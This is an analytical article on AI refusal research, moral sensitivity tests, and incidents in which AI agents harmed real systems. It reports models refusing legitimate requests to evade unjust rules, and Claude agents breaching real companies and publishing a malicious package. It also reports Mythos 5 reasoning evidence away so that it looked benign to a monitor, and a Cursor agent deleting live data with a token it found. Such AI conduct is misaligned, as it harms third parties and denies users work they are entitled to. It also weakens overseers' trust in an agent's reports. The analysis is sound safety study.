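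Jin and colleagues had InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reason through each story in steps based on research into how people judge such cases. With this method, InstructGPT beat seven existing models by 6.2 points on a standard accuracy measure. Those models are long out of date. The test also measured only verdicts, and a model can judge correctly that an exception is justified and still refuse to act on it.

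### Refusing to help with bad rules

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested what models do when a user wants help getting around a rule that doesn't deserve obedience. One user is a journalist under authoritarian censorship. Philosophers call a fact a defeater if it cancels or outweighs the usual reason for following a rule. The test has four families of defeated rules plus a control.

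| Family | What the user's story shows |
|---|---|
| Control | The rule is just, legitimate and properly applied |
| Illegitimate authority | Whoever made the rule had no right to, for example because it lies outside their jurisdiction |
| Defective content | The rule itself is bad, for example arbitrary, obsolete or far too costly to obey |
| Unfair application | The rule is sound, but officials enforce it selectively or retroactively, or allow no appeal |
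| Justified exception | The rule is sound and fairly applied, but this user has a strong reason to break it, such as an emergency |

Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, wrote the 1,290 requests, which involve 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and families. Automated checks rejected a request if the story left it unclear whether the rule was defeated, if a reasonable person could defend the rule, or if the user's method, such as forgery, gave a separate reason to refuse. Two reviewers each approved 98% of a sample of 200 requests.

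Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families. Each configuration was a particular model with its reasoning turned on or off. The researchers counted a reply as help only if it gave concrete steps the user could follow. A reply that offered sympathy or suggested legal channels counted as a refusal, even if it was long and friendly.

The models refused 75.4% of the requests to evade defeated rules. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the controls, so a defeater made them about 20 percentage points more likely to help. They helped most often (32.9%) when the authority was illegitimate and least often (22.7%) when a sound rule had a justified exception.

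The models discussed whether the defeater undermined the rule in 57.5% of their replies about defeated rules, compared with 4.5% for the controls. This discussion appeared in 56.5% of the refusals, which implies that it appeared in about 61% of the helpful replies. Whether a model discussed the defeater is therefore a poor predictor of whether it helped.

Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognise that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway. This is slightly stronger than their measurement supports, because they counted a reply as discussing the defeater even if the model decided that the rule still stood. Some of these refusals may have come from misjudging the rule, and others from failing to act on a correct judgement.

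The families of models differed widely. The five configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the requests about defeated rules, and reasoning made no real difference (9.7% with it, 9.9% without). Grok 4, from xAI, helped with 58.0%, but also with 33.5% of the controls. Pattison and colleagues call it more permissive, not more discerning. Its gap of 24.5 points is actually slightly larger than the average, but it got there while helping users evade one sound rule in three. Claude and Gemini models did best at telling the two kinds of request apart, though no model combined frequent help on defeated rules with rare help on sound ones. (Most of these companies have released newer models since.)

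In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar, who co-wrote the study, attributes the refusals to the training models get after learning from text, and thinks OpenAI's published rules for its models explain GPT's results. The differences between companies fit that explanation, as do the discussions of defeaters, which suggest that the models have at least some of the ability they need. But the study didn't vary the training, so it can't confirm the cause.

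A refusal is also not always a mistake. The test treats each user's story as true, but a deployed model gets only the user's side and usually can't check it. Someone who wants to evade a sound rule can describe it as unjust. As with Schauer's police officer, a policy of making exceptions has to account for users who are lying or wrong.

An automated check flagged 57.4% of the requests about defeated rules as needing knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get past security systems. Lazar later said that the cases involved no prospect of harm, which seems to conflict with that figure, though Pattison and colleagues allow that the check may have flagged too many. Risk explains only part of the result, because the models still refused 59.6% of the requests that the check did not flag. On those, the gap between defeated rules and controls was 33.3 points, compared with 9.2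 points on the flagged ones.

### How far to trust an AI judge

GPT-5.4 graded the replies, without knowing which model had written them. On whether a reply helped, deflected or flatly refused, it agreed closely with two human reviewers, with kappa scores of 0.89 and 0.93. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.)

The scores were only 0.59 and 0.51 on whether a reply discussed the defeater. The judge found a discussion more often than the reviewers did, so the true rate of discussion is probably below 57.5%. When the judge found no discussion, the reviewers agreed 96% of the time.

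The judge also checked whether refusals rested on a separate harm, such as physical danger, and reported such a harm in about 70% of the unhelpful replies. The reviewers found fewer, so the judge's count probably overstates how many refusals were well grounded.

A judge's instructions can matter as much as its ability. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used one judge model with 12 versions of its prompt. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge rated harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the prompt without changing its structure moved the figure by 20.1 points. The 75.4% is probably much more stable, because "harmful" is a vaguer standard than "gives steps the user could follow". Still, small differences between models in studies like these deserve little weight.

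### Requests that only look harmful

Most research on over-refusal is about a different mistake. XSTest, the first test made to measure over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts. Across 32 models, it found a correlation of 0.89 between how safe a model was and how often it refused harmless requests, which suggested that developers were making models safer partly by accepting more needless refusals.

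A model that refuses the Harry Potter question has miscategorized it, since nobody is asking for help with a crime. The journalist evading the censor is asking for help breaking a rule, so a model that categorizes the request as rule-breaking is correct, but it is wrong to refuse for that reason alone. A model could therefore get a perfect score on XSTest and still refuse every request in *Blind Refusal*.

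Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on ten public collections of prompts in August 2026 and found that they rarely failed the older over-refusal tests. But of the roughly 7,000 prompts that were not plainly harmful, each model refused between 9 and 144 on some tries and answered them on others. The form of a request also mattered. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models complied every time with 263 of them.

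Some refusals come from classifiers that are separate from the model. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 itself very rarely refuses harmless prompts in areas such as user wellbeing and bias. Anthropic says in its report on the next version, Fable 5.1, that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses because it chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber capabilities. Training the model to weigh facts that override the usual rule would not help with requests the classifiers have already blocked.

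### Requests that only look harmless

The opposite error is to help with a request because it resembles safe ones, even though some fact about it makes it dangerous. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests for both errors by keeping a biology task the same and changing its subject. In one set of prompts, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the first prompt, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second and a bacterial toxin that the US government controls in the third. There are 47 sets like this.

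To score a model, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, which is in effect

J = P(refuse | dangerous target) − P(refuse | harmless target)

A model scores zero on this measure whether it refuses everything or nothing. The 20-point gap in *Blind Refusal* is the same kind of measure.

The 19 models flatly refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of prompts. Refusing more often did not mean choosing better. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting the dangerous targets. Three models failed to refuse a separate group of 15 prompts that every model should refuse.

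A low J is not always a fault. Scientists have good reasons to work on toxins, and half of the 18 leading models tended to give partial, cautious help with the most dangerous targets. Such help may sometimes be the best answer, but a count of refusals does not distinguish it from careless help.

In RefusalBench, the user names the target. Often, though, the model has to infer the dangerous fact from information elsewhere in the material. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) took 100 harmful requests and either stated each one outright or scattered it through the text in pieces that the model had to combine to see what the user wanted. It then surrounded the requests with up to 64,000 tokens (fragments of words) of other text.

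| Share of safe responses | No added text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b, aim stated | 97% | 91% |
| GPT-oss-120b, aim pieced together | 96% | 68% |
| GPT-oss-20b, aim stated | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-oss-20b, aim pieced together | 92% | 51% |

With no added text, the larger model was about as safe when it had to work out the aim as when the aim was stated. Adding text while the aim was stated made it only slightly less safe. It became much less safe when it had to work out the aim from a long text, as an agent must when it reads through a long set of files. Both models tested are open models from OpenAI and are well behind the strongest current ones.

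### Details that shouldn't matter

Before a model can weigh the relevant facts, it has to identify them. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how well models do this.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short emotional passages or pictures before moral questions and measured how the probability of each answer changed. For example, a passage about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell might come before a question about whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. After an unpleasant passage, the small Llama 3.2 model's probability of choosing the plainly moral action fell by an average of 30 points.

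A neutral passage came within 9 points of the same result, so most of that fall was not due to the unpleasantness. But in a second test, where models judged other people's behaviour, an unpleasant passage raised the probability that Gemma 3 would call an action wrong. The increase was 48 points compared with no passage and 53 points compared with a neutral one. Telling models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help.

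Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reused the written passages from that study in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They added three kinds of noise to the 1,000 moral cases in their test, MORPH-1K: the emotional passages, irrelevant details within the case, and unrelated earlier conversations. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case with and without the noise, then used a program to score how similar the two lists were in meaning.

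The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the average similarity stayed between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for two unrelated cases had an average similarity of about 0.61. A much weaker model, with half a billion parameters, fell to about that level under some kinds of noise, so the measure can detect at least a severe failure.

| | Shaw and colleagues | Kilov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
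| Models | Mostly small, plus GPT-4.1 | Eight, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Reasoning before answering | Little or none in the main tests | High effort |
| What they measured | Probability of each verdict | Similarity of lists of relevant features |
| Result | Verdicts often moved, less so for GPT-4.1 | Lists stayed similar |

Both results can be right. Larger models with time to reason may be harder to distract, and Shaw and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to such models. The two studies also measured different things. A model can list the same considerations twice but weigh them differently the second time, which would change its verdict but not its MORPH-1K score.

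An average similarity score can also stay high when a model loses the one feature that matters. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case, and the noise makes it drop the defeater, the fact that should decide the case. If the other nine still match at 0.86 and the best match for the missing one is 0.61, the average is (9 × 0.86 + 0.61) / 10 = 0.835, which is well within the range of the reported averages.

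Lazar, who also worked on MORPH-1K, claims more broadly that a model's moral competence is "solved or solvable" when it reasons about a single case in writing. Part of the evidence concerns MoReBench, for which philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for moral dilemmas. The best models met only about 60–70% of the criteria, but no human had taken the same test. When Lazar and a colleague had models write the criteria, as the philosophers had, the models scored as high as 89%. Models' scores on the original test also rose significantly when the researchers removed ambiguities from the philosophers' criteria.

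This is good evidence that models can analyse a written dilemma about as well as experts. It is weaker evidence about how they handle unusual cases in practice, as Lazar largely accepts. Someone who has reduced a real situation to under 500 words has already decided most of what is relevant. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, covers 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. Only one of them gave models a raw stream of information from which they had to extract the morally relevant details. Only three tested whether a model can detect when it needs more information, which it would have to do before asking how a promise was made.

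### Details that should matter

A model can be stable under irrelevant changes and still fail to respond to relevant ones. A model that answered every case with the same list ("consider honesty, harm and fairness") would be perfectly stable but would miss every fact that overrides the usual rule. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability is necessary but not sufficient. Testing whether a model responds to relevant changes requires changing a fact that ought to change the answer.

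Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, ran such a test on Moral Stories, a collection of short descriptions of moral and immoral actions. A classifier that its creators had trained on these stories was right 99.8% of the time. Fitzgerald rewrote 188 stories, changing as few as three to five words to flip the correct label. In one, a child gives her classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones. A similar classifier was right on about 51% of the rewritten stories.

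Because every edit reversed the correct answer, a score of 51% means that the classifier changed its answer about half the time. A classifier that ignored the edits would have scored close to zero rather than 50%. When the edit replaced only an object, as with the cigarettes, the classifier scored 26%, so it kept its old answer in roughly three cases out of four, though there were only 23 such edits.

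The same classifier also wrongly changed some answers when Fitzgerald added phrases that prejudged the case, such as saying that Sam "behaves morally" by shooting a man who took a parking space. Its accuracy fell to 77%.

Fitzgerald wrote the edits and decided the new labels alone, and the classifier was a small one built on RoBERTa, a model from 2019. Current language models would very probably notice the candy. The closest recent counterpart, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), also makes small edits to dilemmas, but its edits are deliberately irrelevant, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence of background. Its results therefore don't show whether newer models would pass Fitzgerald's test. The medication questions from Hou and colleagues test this more directly, and even the best model often answered incorrectly when one relevant detail changed.

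In another experiment Lazar describes, researchers varied something relevant. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each clearly better than the one below it. A ladder might run from saving one life to saving thousands. Models then chose between each rung and each of 30 unrelated statements. If a model's preferences are coherent, a higher rung should win at least as often as a lower one.

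The best models scored only 70–80% on this, although they put the rungs themselves in the right order about 97% of the time. They didn't consistently apply that order when comparing a rung with something else. They were more coherent about statements resembling those in their safety training, so Lazar suspects that the values they learn there don't extend far beyond it. That is still a hypothesis, and choices between arbitrary statements may be weak evidence of how a model treats a real exception.

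A model that judges well in writing may act differently when it has tools. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) gave models 94 fictional scenarios in which pursuing an assigned goal would cause harm, with all the facts they needed in the prompt. The models chose the harmful action 48% of the time when they described their next action in a sentence, and 74% of the time when they had to act by calling a software tool in the same scenarios.

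## Agents misled by a correct task description

A model with tools can also be misinformed about what its actions will affect. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models got into the systems of real organisations during a security exercise, and part of what Anthropic had told them about the exercise was false.

Each model was doing a capture-the-flag challenge, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information (the "flag"). Anthropic uses these challenges to measure a model's hacking skills before release, so it leaves off some of the safeguards that customers get. It told the models that the exercise was simulated and had no internet access. They were in an exercise, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the test environment, had left them with internet access. The prompts also didn't specify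 which systems the models were allowed to attack.

That omission does little harm in a sealed exercise, because everything a model can reach belongs to the exercise. When the model could also reach the internet, "security exercise" was still the right name for the task, but it no longer implied that the owner of each system had agreed to the attack.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The reviewers found three incidents across six runs, four of them against the same company. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The models hadn't broken out of anything, and Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised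 real-world systems during testing* on this point.

Each model also relied on a narrower label for the system it attacked, and that label was correct too.

| Model | Correct label | Property that differed | Evidence the model had | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Has the target's name | Belonged to a real company outside the exercise | A live website with hundreds of users | Recognised that the site was real and continued |
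| Claude Mythos 5 | The place where the target gets its software | Was open to the public, so outsiders were exposed | Genuine security certificates, and outside machines installing its software | Continued until the session timed out |
| An internal research model | Next to the target on the network | Belonged to an unrelated company | Genuine certificates, and later a real company's name | Got into one company's system, then stopped |
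| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Reachable from the exercise | Belonged to an unrelated third party | Signs that the machines might be unrelated, which it noted briefly | Tried to give up eight times, but continued until its budget ran out |

### Honest mistakes or excuses?

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up, writing that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. In September, it revised this view and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. It now describes two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm.

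To separate these from honest error, Anthropic's researchers paused the recorded runs at various points and questioned the model. They also reran the model from those points with altered evidence. Anthropic did this analysis itself, but it has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

Opus 4.7 came closest to making an honest mistake, though a careless one. It spent most of its run attacking the fictional company without finding the flag, then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' records and deleted an account. It had identified the site as real but assumed that the company was taking part because the name matched and the site was reachable.

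When questioned during the attack, it said 89% of the time that it was dealing with a real company and 75% of the time that it had permission. A real company could have agreed to take part, so the first answer doesn't by itself prove that the attack was wrong. But when the researchers asked it to estimate the probabilities of what the site might be, it gave an average of 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. That is a large risk to take with someone else's records, given that the break-even chance of hitting live data in the storage example was about 0.5%.

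With the evidence unchanged, Opus 4.7 acted against the site in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate, at 67%. A notice on the site that access wasn't permitted cut it to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. So Opus 4.7 responded to a lack of permission when somebody pointed it out, but it raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

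### The model that explained the evidence away

Anthropic is most worried about the case involving Mythos 5. A document in the exercise mentioned a software package that the fictional company's staff would install from PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from. The package didn't exist, so Mythos 5 published a malicious one under that name. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that check new packages. One system leaked its login details, which the model used to get into its owner's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

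Early on, Mythos 5 reasoned that if this was the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the certificates and partly because the date was in 2026. It spent much of the run trying to get an email account, and even looked for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters.

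Its starting assumption was reasonable, since Anthropic had told it that there was no internet access. How far the evidence should have moved it depends on how much likelier each sign was on the real internet than in a simulation:

odds of real after the evidence = odds of real before × (likelihood ratio of sign 1) × (likelihood ratio of sign 2) × …

Suppose the assurance justified odds of 1,000 to 1 against the internet being real. Ten independent signs, each only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would bring the odds to about even. Mythos 5 took signs of reality as proof that the simulation was elaborate, which amounts to treating each sign as equally likely in both cases and leaving the odds unchanged. That can be right for a single sign, because designers of such exercises do add realistic details, but it is much less plausible for a whole working internet with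 strangers on it.

To measure the bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each action's result in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said the evidence was real after only 1% of its actions. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies saw none of the earlier context, including the assurance that the exercise was offline.

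The change in Mythos 5's answers over time is harder to excuse. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the 250th of its 1,881 actions, that share had dropped to about 15%, even though evidence that the internet was real was growing. It also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described the answer as a private note that no operator would read (27%, compared with 13%).

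Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. In reruns from the point where it was about to commit to the plan, adding such evidence raised the share in which it noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, as before. When told outright that the system was live on the public internet, it never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. So the model would stop to avoid harming someone, but only when it was nearly certain that the harm would be real.

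A reminder to stay within the named systems worked 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time once the model had taken three more turns. Anthropic suspects that the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing also biased how it read new evidence.

None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text gave some signs of unspoken doubt. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the translation indicated that something was real. But these translations can contain fabrications, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

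Whether or not Mythos 5 believed the explanation, it was persuasive. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could.

### The model that stopped

The research model's target shut down automatically partway through the exercise. While looking for it, the model reached the internet, wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning on whether what it had found was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It assumed neighbouring systems were other competitors' targets and got into one of them. Later, without prompting, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

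In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had done this, and said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. The reruns weaken that interpretation, because the model stopped within ten actions of the moment of recognition only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances aren't independent, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

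Replacing the real name with a made-up one cut the rate from 5.5% to zero. Inserting a statement that the company was real into the model's own reasoning made the model stop every time.

The research model was also more open to correction than Mythos 5. When asked whether its reasoning had been biased, it always agreed, at least partly, that it had. When the researchers changed the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it always ended the task soon after its target went down.

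The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the command for giving up didn't work. It then got into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. It never described its surroundings as simulated or questioned whether it had permission. Anthropic has studied this run less closely and finds it the least worrying of the four, largely because of the attempts to quit.

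In three of the four incidents, the model looked elsewhere only after it had failed with its assigned target. Mythos 5, the exception, chose its plan early.

### Why "simulated" was so easy to believe

Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one is usually right. Anthropic suggests that this may make its models lean towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure. Such training would include no examples of the combination that mattered, a task described as simulated that reached real people. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by reasoning that the setting was simulated. It was right about the setting, so the outcome would not have taught it to doubt that assumption.

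Anthropic found no single cause, but it did find that it had left some tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, including tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't succeed. Anthropic had suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and it now considers leaving them out a mistake.

It also tested newer models in simulated versions of the exercise whose only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating that the setting was fake. They were right, so we can't tell from these figures what the models would do on the real internet.

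The wording of the prompt may also matter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim about the environment, and if it is false, it misleads the model about everything it finds. An instruction still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network.

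Better wording would not have removed the whole problem, though. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. Similar conduct also does not always begin with a misreading. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

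### The deleted database

PocketOS, whose backups were mentioned earlier, makes software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the storage volume that held the live data of PocketOS's customers.

Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in "staging", a test copy of the software where mistakes shouldn't reach customers. It ran into a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It used an access token, a kind of digital key, that it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings.

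"Staging work" described the job accurately, but the live system used the volume, so the job didn't have the usual safety of staging. The agent may also have mislabelled the volume, but neither Crane nor the hosting company, Railway, makes clear whether staging used it too.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the deletion but differs from Crane's account on several points.

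| | Crane, soon after the deletion | Railway, a few days later |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every Railway token gives full access | Narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious, and this one gave access to the whole account |
| Safeguards | The deletion needed no confirmation | Deletions by this route took effect at once, while those made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours |
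| Backups | They were on the same volume, and the newest usable one was three months old | Separate off-site backups survived |
| The data | Three months of bookings were gone | All of it was recovered |

Both sides had reason to defend themselves, and Crane wrote before Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes his April 27 post announcing the recovery. Until then, PocketOS had worked from the old backup, as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports.

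The agent's instructions and reasons are less well established. Railway could confirm the request its servers received, but the rest comes mainly from Crane and from what the agent wrote when Crane asked for an explanation. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it had been given. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that models produce such text from patterns in their training and the conversation, and that they can be eager to appease. The Anthropic reruns support this caution, because Opus 4.7 usually claimed to have permission when first asked but always conceded that it didn't when the researchers pressed it.

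Even if the agent's explanation is accurate, its guess accounts for only part of the harm. If the token had been limited to staging, the same guess would have produced an error message. The 48-hour delay that Railway has since added would have let somebody reverse the deletion that afternoon. Without the off-site backups, three months of records would probably have been lost for good. An agent could not tell from the label "staging" which of these conditions held.

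### What the incidents can't show about frequency

The chance that a model in this position will attack a real system could be far higher than six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The 141,006 runs are those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which access was actually open and the model had no legitimate way left to finish, but Anthropic does not give that count. The 82% from the simulated exercise is probably too high, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

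Neither figure applies to ordinary use, where customers' models have more safeguards and few people ask them to break into anything. The incidents are also not a sound basis for ranking the models, since each model faced a different challenge and three of the four incidents consist of a single run.

For coding agents, there isn't even a poor estimate of the total number of jobs to compare failures against. The PocketOS incident became known because the company's founder wrote about it. Nobody has counted the staging jobs in which an agent deleted the right volume, or those in which it deleted the wrong one and somebody quietly restored it. Harm can also go unnoticed. When Anthropic contacted the organisations from its July report, the two it reached had not detected the intrusions.

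Incident databases don't solve this, because they depend on what gets reported and when. For example, in the OECD's incident monitor, the AI-generated summary of *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss" but leaves out the recovery.

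## Detecting that a category has stopped predicting its consequences

An operator who records what follows each action can notice when a category has become a poor predictor of consequences. Often the operator has no such record, because harm goes unreported or takes months to appear. The operator can then examine the inputs, write test cases or look for signs inside the model, but these methods give weaker evidence about consequences than observing them directly.

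### Counting errors

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) dates from 2004, and many later methods copy its design. It assumes that a model's error rate should fall or stay level as cases accumulate, so a clear rise suggests that something has changed. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) and *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) describe the steps:

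1. After case *i*, compare the prediction with the true outcome and update the error rate pᵢ, the share of all cases so far that the model got wrong.
2. Calculate the standard deviation sᵢ = √(pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) / i), which measures how far the rate tends to stray by chance.
3. If pᵢ + sᵢ is the lowest sum so far, store the two numbers as p_min and s_min.
4. Give a warning if pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2 × s_min, and raise the alarm if it reaches p_min + 3 × s_min.

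Suppose the lowest point is an error rate of 5% after 1,000 cases. The standard deviation is then √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.69 points, which puts the warning threshold at 6.4% and the alarm threshold at 7.1%. DDM compares these thresholds with the error rate plus its current standard deviation, so the error rate itself has to reach only about 5.7% for a warning and 6.3% for an alarm. If the model then gets 20% of new cases wrong, the warning comes after roughly 50 more cases and the alarm after roughly 100.

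According to *Learning under Concept Drift*, the system then retrains on the data it gathered between the warning and the alarm. Here that would be about 50 cases, including only ten errors, which is very little to learn from.

For the storage agent, an error is a deletion that destroys live data. Suppose the agent destroyed one live volume early in its first 1,000 deletions, and the share of live volumes then rises from 0.1% to 5%. The next loss triggers a warning and the one after that the alarm. This typically takes only about 40 deletions, but by then two more sets of customer records are gone.

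DDM reacts more slowly after a long stable period, because pᵢ averages over every case since the start. If the jump from 5% to 20% came after 100,000 cases, the alarm would take more than 900 further cases. Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) avoids this by keeping a window of results and looking for a point that splits it into an older and a newer part with clearly different error rates. When it finds one, it drops the older part. The window sizes adjust automatically, so the operator doesn't have to guess in advance how quickly things will change (*Automatic Learning to Detect Concept Drift*, 2021).

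False alarms are more likely than DDM's thresholds suggest. *From XAI to MLOps* equates these thresholds with 95% and 99% confidence, but DDM checks again after every case, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows over thousands of checks.

A true alarm doesn't identify its cause either, so the operator still has to find out whether the mix of subgroups has changed or the effect of the action has. DDM monitors the error rate, so it misses a change in the inputs that leaves that rate the same but responds to one that brings in more of the cases the model gets wrong. It also counts every error equally, so ten disposable volumes kept by mistake look worse than one lost database. Tracking average harm would fix that, but rare, large losses make the average fluctuate sharply.

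### Late and missing outcomes

Methods that track errors need prompt feedback, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) calls this need the main challenge for such methods. Suppose the storage agent deletes 100 volumes a day, 5% of them live, and customers take a week to report missing data. However good the detector is, the agent will have destroyed about 35 live volumes before the first report arrives.

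Some outcomes are never reported. If customers report only one loss in ten, a true loss rate of 5% appears in the records as 0.5%. That is about the break-even rate for deleting temporary volumes, so the agent would seem to be doing no harm on average.

The system's own actions also determine which outcomes anyone can observe. An agent that keeps every "permanent" volume gets no evidence about which ones it could have deleted safely. A hospital that sends every asthmatic to intensive care can't tell from its own records how they would have done at home.

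An operator can fill some of these gaps by checking a random sample before the agent acts. If 5% of temporary volumes are live, checking 100 gives a 99.4% chance of finding at least one. If 0.5% are live, the chance is 39%, so the operator needs a much larger sample near the break-even point.

### Finding the group behind an average

Slice discovery is an automated search for small subgroups whose errors don't show up in an average. A program describes each case by a set of features, groups similar cases together and ranks the groups by error rate. A person then looks at the worst groups and tries to work out what the cases in each have in common. Early versions include the automatic grouping that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used on chest X-rays and the search that Ji and colleagues ran for patients on whom an older model did worse.

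A search through many groups will usually turn up some that look bad by luck. Suppose a model's true error rate is 5% in every group, and a program divides 10,000 cases into 200 groups of 50. About two of the groups will have observed error rates of 14% or more. The usual safeguard is to test each suspicious group again on new cases, which takes time if the group is rare.

Slice discovery needs outcomes too, to identify which cases the model got wrong. It also fails if nothing in the records separates live volumes from disposable ones, because the losses will then be spread evenly across all groups.

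### When only the inputs are available

An operator who has no data on outcomes can compare current inputs with earlier ones. Bayram and colleagues point out that this can raise false alarms, because inputs often change in ways that don't affect the predictions. For example, if a storage company adopted a new naming scheme for its volumes, the comparison might raise an alarm even though deleting volumes was as safe as before.

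Out-of-distribution detection applies the idea to a single input. The detector scores how much the input differs from the training data and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. There are several ways to compute the score.

| Method | What makes an input look unusual | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The model gives even its top answer a low probability | A model can be confident about something it has never met |
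| Autoencoder | A network that learned to compress and rebuild the training inputs rebuilds this one badly | A flexible network can also rebuild some unfamiliar inputs well |
| Ensemble | Several models that learned from different samples of the training data disagree | Disagreement mainly reflects thin training data, which is only one kind of anomaly |
| Deep SVDD (support vector data description) | A network that maps the training inputs into a small sphere puts this one outside it | A small but important detail may hardly affect the score |

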